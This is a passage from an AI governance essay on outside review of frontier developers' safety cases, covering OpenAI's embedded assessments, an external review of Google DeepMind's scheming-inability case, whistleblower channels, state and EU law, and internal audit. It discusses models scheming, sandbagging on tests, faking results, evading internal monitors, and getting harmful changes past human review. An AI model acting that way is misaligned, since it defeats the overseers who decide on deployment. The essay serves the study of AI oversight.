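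Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The review is narrow but useful, because the Safety Advisory Group and Altman rely on those tests when they decide whether to release a model.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover four matters that affect independence:

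- **Access.** Assessors agree the scope of their work with OpenAI and do it in a secure environment on site.
- **Disputes.** There is a process for oversight and for resolving disagreements.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Assessors disclose conflicts, and there are cool-off periods, which normally limit how soon someone can move between two organisations.
- **Publication.** There are responsible disclosure periods, which normally give a company time to fix a problem before outsiders describe it.

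Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused it access to an important system, Apollo could presumably say so, and readers would know not to take a lack of findings about that system as reassurance.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

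Employee-level access would matter because an assessor limited to an agreed subject can miss a problem outside it. OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public, but an assessor reviewing alignment tests might never have seen that activity. The assessors also have no role in the Preparedness Framework's release procedure, so Altman could approve a model before they finish, or after they criticise the evidence for it.

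In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny, but a reviewer with continuing access could check the fixes.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

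In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic understanding of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

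Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case as if someone were using it to decide on deployment. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid adopting one another's views. They then made their own map of how the model could cause harm, searched each step for doubts that could overturn it, and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the safety case did not justify deployment. They were following safety researcher Nancy Leveson's suggestion that reviewers try to show that a system is not safe to deploy.

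The reviewers found the first step poorly supported. Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues cite as counterexamples two accidents in which one change got past the normal checks without anyone being stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes.

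The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves used to define severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a saboteur has to hide an intention as well as an error. But if reviewers can miss a disastrous change that nobody tried to hide, a model may not need to be as stealthy as the best humans to get one past them.

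The second step was somewhat stronger. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. One reason is that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Barrett and colleagues also found several basic questions unanswered:

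- What counts as severe harm?
- Does the case cover only the model, or also the tools and memory that Google connects to it?
- Does "internal deployment" mean Google DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees?
- How long does the case remain valid as Google improves its models?
- Did anyone use the case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro?

The last question affects how harshly to judge the rest, because a research paper can leave gaps for later work, but an approver who relied on it would need them filled. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field. They could make these criticisms because Google DeepMind published its argument and tests, which companies with weaker cases may prefer not to do.

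The review recommends that developers tell reviewers which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and where staff will use it, share their risk analysis, and identify the parts of their own argument they trust least. It also recommends that trusted reviewers see confidential evidence under controlled conditions, and that reviewers form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's.

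Time is the main obstacle to outside review. One round took about four person-months, and there was no second round in which Google DeepMind could respond. The paper is dated 23 April 2026, five months after Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 3 Pro, a later model than the one reviewed. To influence a launch, reviewers would have to start while the model was in development, which requires the kind of access that embedded assessors are only now beginning to get.

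### What employees can report

Employees can challenge a decision before any outsider knows about it. Anthropic's policy on noncompliance and retaliation gives them a formal way to do so. It carries out a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which in version 2.2 committed the company to:

- let staff report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously
- protect them from retaliation
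- send complaints about the officer to one or more directors
- investigate reports, correct confirmed breaches and keep the board informed of serious cases

Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Complaints about the officer must go to directors, because he helps approve the decisions that staff might complain about. But the channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, and the policy has had fewer rules since February 2026. An employee who thinks the officer approved a Risk Report despite an unacceptable risk may have no breach to report, because the policy does not set a maximum risk. The better way to raise that concern is through the internal feedback that the two executives receive with each draft report.

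OpenAI's Preparedness Framework invites employees to report possible violations under a separate company policy on raising concerns. In October 2026, a dispute over three dismissals raised doubts about how safe OpenAI's staff feel speaking up.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI and wrote their letter to its safety oversight bodies a week after the company dismissed them. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. All three were therefore close to the evidence that outside reviewers and the company's own approvers need.

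In the letter, Korbak and colleagues respond to several accusations:

| Accusation or rumour | Their response |
|---|---|
| They leaked information for a news article about AI designs that are harder to monitor | They did not, and the article undermined their own work |
| Korbak and Balesni shared too much with outsiders | Their jobs required close contact with outsiders, and they followed the rules as they then stood |
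| Wang read an executive's email | She had authorised access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| They were involved in sharing a memo at board level | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake |

This account comes from three people defending their reputations. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, and the letter does not establish whether OpenAI did. But their wider argument does not depend on that. They write that the rules for working with outside investigators were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. If employees do not know what they may share, cautious ones will share less, and outside reviewers will learn less.

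The three asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments the following month, which partly meets the first request. The third would take little effort and would also protect OpenAI, since the company could then discipline employees for breaking a rule they knew about.

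The dismissals also affect the Safety and Security Committee, which relies on its contact with safety staff. If even a few employees are afraid to speak openly to the committee, that could weaken it more than a change to its formal powers would.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to explain how they manage severe risks. The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it.

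| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Describe the governance practices that put the company's framework into effect | Similar to SB 53 | Assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risks |
| Disclosure | Publish the framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
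| Whistleblowing | No retaliation against certain safety staff, and an anonymous reporting channel | No equivalent protection | Tell staff about their protections and do not retaliate |
| Approval of a safety case | None | None | None |

SB 53 comes closest to addressing misalignment in its rules on internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. State officials can therefore learn about a risk that the public cannot see, but the law gives them no power to reject the assessment.

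California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is less than a millionth of its value, and the bad publicity would probably hurt more. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a company that never names an approver can't violate its framework by having someone else approve.

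A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have decided for itself that the risk was reasonable, but a court could have disagreed. The state dropped the ban when it amended the law to resemble California's.

The EU code gives the most detail on who does what inside a company. Signatories commit to clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation", and Google DeepMind used almost the same words in the governance section it restored in April 2026. But Google DeepMind can satisfy the code by explaining its arrangements to the AI Office, so European officials may know more than the public about who approves its safety cases.

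The European Commission also has the strongest power over a model. It can investigate a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU and require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore veto a model's availability in Europe, but this is not a power of approval, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the developer from using it internally in California.

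The OpenAI dispute illustrates the limits of SB 53's whistleblower protection. The law covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably included the three who lost their jobs. They can report concerns about a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who gives the same document to a regulator and an evaluator may therefore be protected only for the disclosure to the regulator.

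The law requires large developers to give their officers and directors the reports from the anonymous channel, and the company's responses, at least once a quarter. A director might then learn of a missed safety review from these reports, whereas OpenAI's directors had to rely on a chance conversation to learn about the test in India. But a report could still take up to three months to reach directors, which is a long time if staff are already using a dangerous model.

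Courts usually become involved later still. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case could force OpenAI to disclose internal documents and make other companies more careful. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a lawsuit over an irreversible catastrophe would be of little use except as a deterrent. The conditions that the attorneys general negotiated for OpenAI's board committee apply earlier, but they arose from the states' authority over a charity, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no equivalent.

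### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that these companies should set up internal audit teams, which are common in banks and other large firms. An internal audit team checks whether the company's risk management works. Its members are employees, but the team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, so directors would have a source of information that does not depend on the executives.

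For a misalignment safety case, an auditor could check facts that an evaluator with six weeks on site might not reach:

- Did the executives see the strongest objections before they approved the case?
- Does the monitoring cover all the systems that the case claims it covers?
- Did staff change a threshold after seeing a model's results?
- Did anyone follow up on earlier warnings?

Barrett and colleagues support this idea in their third counter-case, where they argue that tests of a model are never sufficient on their own and that a safety case also needs evidence about the organisation and its processes, as in aviation or nuclear power. The EU code also supports it. Signatories are asked to assign someone to give the board assurance about risk management, and an internal audit team could do this.

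Unlike METR, an internal audit team could read everything Anthropic redacted, because its report would stay inside the company, and it would not need to negotiate for access before each review. At OpenAI, such a team could give the part-time members of the Safety and Security Committee the staff they seem to lack. Schuett suggests that auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports, which would give employees an alternative to reporting to the executives whose decisions they want to question.

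Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that management can capture it, and that its value depends on how well its staff can spot bad practices. The last problem is especially serious for misalignment, because an experienced bank auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step of its procedure without noticing that a model could fake the test results. Companies would have to recruit some auditors from the small group of people who understand alignment research, many of whom already work for the teams under review or for METR.

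Anthropic already has something similar in its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which wrote a critical review of the 2025 sabotage report. The team could become an audit function if it reported to the directors the trust elects and only they could dismiss its head. Its members would still be Anthropic employees, and probably shareholders, so the company would also need to keep their finances from depending on the launches they audit, for example by paying them in cash instead of shares.
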